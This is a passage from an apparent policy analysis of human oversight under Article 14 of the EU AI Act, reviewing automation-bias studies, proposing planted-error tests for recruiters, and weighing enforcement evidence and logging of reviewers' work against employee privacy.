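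The maker of an infusion pump, for example, which delivers a drug at a set rate, describes who will use the pump, where and for what. It lists the mistakes they could make, such as entering 100 instead of 10, and identifies the situations in which a mistake could injure a patient. It tests early versions with users and changes the screen or buttons where people go wrong. Finally, nurses or other typical users carry out the dangerous tasks on the finished design. The maker investigates each mistake and either changes the pump or explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

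An assessor can check most of this from the file, including whether the participants resembled real users, whether the test included the tasks most likely to cause harm, and whether the maker found out why a nurse entered the wrong dose or just recorded that she did. But like the device standard on risk management, IEC 62366-1 sets no figure for what is safe enough.

Small tests are also poor at measuring how often people will make mistakes, though they are good at revealing why. If 15 nurses try the pump and none enters a wrong dose, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

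It is hard to say whether following the process has made devices safer in use, because there does not seem to be a controlled comparison of injuries from devices developed with and without it. Incident reports can't settle the matter either, because hospitals don't report every mistake and a report rarely shows how many times people used the device without trouble. It is reasonable to think the tests prevent some injuries, since makers find faults and fix them before sale. But the process doesn't ensure that hospitals have enough staff, and a nurse alone on a busy ward may silence a well-designed pump's alarm without looking at the pump.

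AI oversight would be harder to test in this way than dosing with a pump. Testers can recognise a wrong dose, but two recruiters may honestly disagree about an applicant. A dosing error can show up within minutes, whereas a recruiter may come to rely on the software only after it has usually been right for months. Providers also update software far more often than makers redesign pumps. A notified body reads the usability file for many medical devices, but nobody outside the company has to read one for recruitment software before it is sold.

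### Do reviewers catch AI errors?

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% even among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures show how strong the effect can be but not how often it occurs in hospitals.

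Training has not removed the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All the doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to consult it, but some received advice containing errors. According to a newsletter by Patel, doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those exposed to errors scored about 14 percentage points lower. Patel attributes the drop to "AI exposure", but both groups had AI advice, so the trial measures the harm from bad advice, not from using AI.

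Reviewers also miss errors in ordinary text. When researchers planted mistakes in AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of them, according to a summary of the study in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

Whether reviewers correct an error can depend on whether they think AI made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, and told them that either a person or an AI system had given the mark. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the more than 1,300 teachers who took part were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they thought it came from AI.

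Two experiments are directly relevant to recruitment, and their results partly conflict. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Of the five, two were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the purpose of the study. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. Some followed biased recommendations even when they rated the recommendations as poor.

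In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, some with a system that ignored gender and nationality, and others with a system that used both and favoured men and Germans. Participants knew which system they had, but they followed the discriminatory one as readily as the fair one. They followed neither closely. Even when the system gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they sometimes overrode the fair system to suit their own prejudices.

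The tasks may explain the difference. Wilson and colleagues made the main candidates about equally qualified, so a recommendation could easily decide the choice. The applicants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study differed in age, education, income and interview score, which gave participants more reasons to disagree with the system.

Too little trust in AI can also be a problem. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. A test of oversight that counted only missed errors would give a perfect score to a recruiter who overrode every output, so a fair test also has to count the correct outputs that people wrongly reject.

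The usual remedies have a mixed record. In the CV experiment, people who first took a test of their unconscious associations were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes. EDPS cites research in which people relied less on a system after seeing it fail during training. Explanations are less dependable. EDPS also describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose worse treatments when wrong recommendations came with simple explanations.

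### What a presumption of conformity would protect

A provider of recruitment software could have a complete file that describes the override button, the training material and the warning about automation bias, and includes a signed report that the provider tested for this bias. If the Commission has cited prEN 18229-3 and the provider has followed it in full, an authority must presume that people can oversee the software effectively. But in the Pakistani trial, faulty advice lowered doctors' scores even though they were trained and completely free to reject it. A presumption based only on documented procedures could therefore protect a product whose overseers miss most of its errors.

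Procedures still make it more likely that somebody has thought about the problem, and they give an authority a record to check. But the standard would be much stronger if the provider had to plant known errors and report how many of them typical users found.

Airports already use a similar method. Software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether he or she found them. A provider of recruitment software could plant CVs that state ten years' experience but from which the system has extracted only three. Reviewers can be tested on such errors because there is a right answer, unlike in the choice of the best applicant.

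If recruiters found 6 of 20 planted errors, the measured detection rate would be 30%, but the true rate could be from about 12% to 54%. That result would show that the recruiters miss many errors, but it would be too imprecise to rank two similar products.

The cited standard will probably require some test for automation bias without setting a minimum detection rate. IEC 62366-1 has no comparable figure, and the logging drafts leave most choices to providers. Experts would also struggle to defend one figure for both credit scoring and face matching. This prediction would be wrong if the cited standard set a numerical minimum for any system other than remote biometric identification.

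The Commission could object to a test without a pass mark, since it asked for criteria that outsiders can verify. If it withheld the presumption of conformity from the clause on bias testing, as it did with the update criteria in EN 18031, providers of recruitment software would only have to explain in writing how they meet that part of Article 14, and would not need a notified body.

### What authorities can prove

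Even without a cited standard, an inspector can check several things in a day.

| Possible breach | Evidence needed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No way to override or stop the system | A trial of the software | Low |
| Nobody assigned to oversee it | The deployer's staff records | Low |
| No oversight measures in the instructions | The instructions | Low |
| The overseer has no real authority | System permissions, internal rules and past overrides | Medium |
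| The overseer has too little time | Caseloads and review times | Medium, if the deployer recorded them |
| Oversight does not work | Known errors that people missed, and proof that adequate oversight would have caught them | High |

Punzi and colleagues have already turned Article 14 into questions about recruitment software that an inspector could use. The questions include whether more than one person reviews each case, and whether overseers can correct a misread CV or change a ranking outside a few predefined exceptions. The answers would show what overseers can do, but not how often they do it well.

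Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, adding a reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class if the reviewer can't in fact overturn its output, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). The Commission could apply the same reasoning about real authority in guidelines on Article 14.

Ineffective oversight is hard to prove even with good statistics. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. EDPS reasonably treats this as a reason to ask whether officers were using their own judgement, but the figure can't show whether they were. Suppose a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. An officer who overrides exactly those 50 agrees with the system 95% of the time, but so does an officer who overrides 50 cases at random and catches only two or three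 of the errors.

In the first two years of the Annex III duties, authorities will therefore probably issue more orders over missing controls, unassigned staff and absent instructions than over oversight that exists but doesn't work. This prediction is wrong if, by December 2029, orders over ineffective oversight are at least as common. Complaints from rejected applicants could make it wrong, as with the prediction about logs.

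When authorities do prove that oversight was ineffective, they will mostly rely on extreme facts, such as a rejection sent two seconds after the score or a recruiter with four seconds for each application. If more than half of these cases rest on measured detection rates, this prediction is wrong too. The prediction will be hard to test because authorities may not publish their evidence.

Many of these orders will probably go to deployers, since the bank appoints the recruiters and sets their workload. Providers will be easier to pursue where the software lacks a function or the instructions omit the time needed for a review.

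### Recording the overseers' work

A log could make some of the harder cases easier to prove. Under Janssen's test, somebody could have intervened only if they had the authority and enough time to do so, and the log would need separate entries for each. A few other entries would help a regulator judge whether people used their chance to intervene.

| Log entry | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
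|---|---|---|
| Time between opening a case and deciding it | Reviews too short to be real | An open screen doesn't prove that anyone read it |
| The system's output and the final decision | How often people override the system, and in which direction | The rate depends on how often the system is wrong |
| Reason for an override | Whether the reviewer corrected an error or followed a prejudice | People may pick the quickest option from a menu |
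| Cases assigned to each reviewer that day | Overload | Some cases take much longer than others |
| Result of planted test cases | How many known errors people catch | Staff may learn to recognise the tests |

The entries are most useful together. A 1% override rate is weak evidence on its own, but it is strong evidence against a bank if its recruiters also spent four seconds on each case and missed most of the planted errors.

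The same entries would let an employer measure how fast each recruiter works and how often they disagree with the software. EU data protection law limits employers to data they need for a stated purpose. In Germany, works councils have a say over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A bank could therefore have good legal reasons to refuse to log review times by name, unless a law or standard clearly required it.

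Monitoring the people who oversee a system could also make their oversight worse. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, managers set targets for the number of notices, and many staff approved them without proper review. Recruiters who expect criticism for being slow will hurry, while those who expect criticism for agreeing with the system too often may override good recommendations or leave a screen open to make a review look longer.

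A workable compromise would replace names with codes, report both times and override rates by team, and let the employer identify a person only when investigating a particular complaint. The tachograph rules offer a partial model, because they limit what data the device may process and who may read it. An authority could still see from team figures that a bank gives its recruiters too little time. Team figures would protect staff less in a small firm, where the team may be one person.
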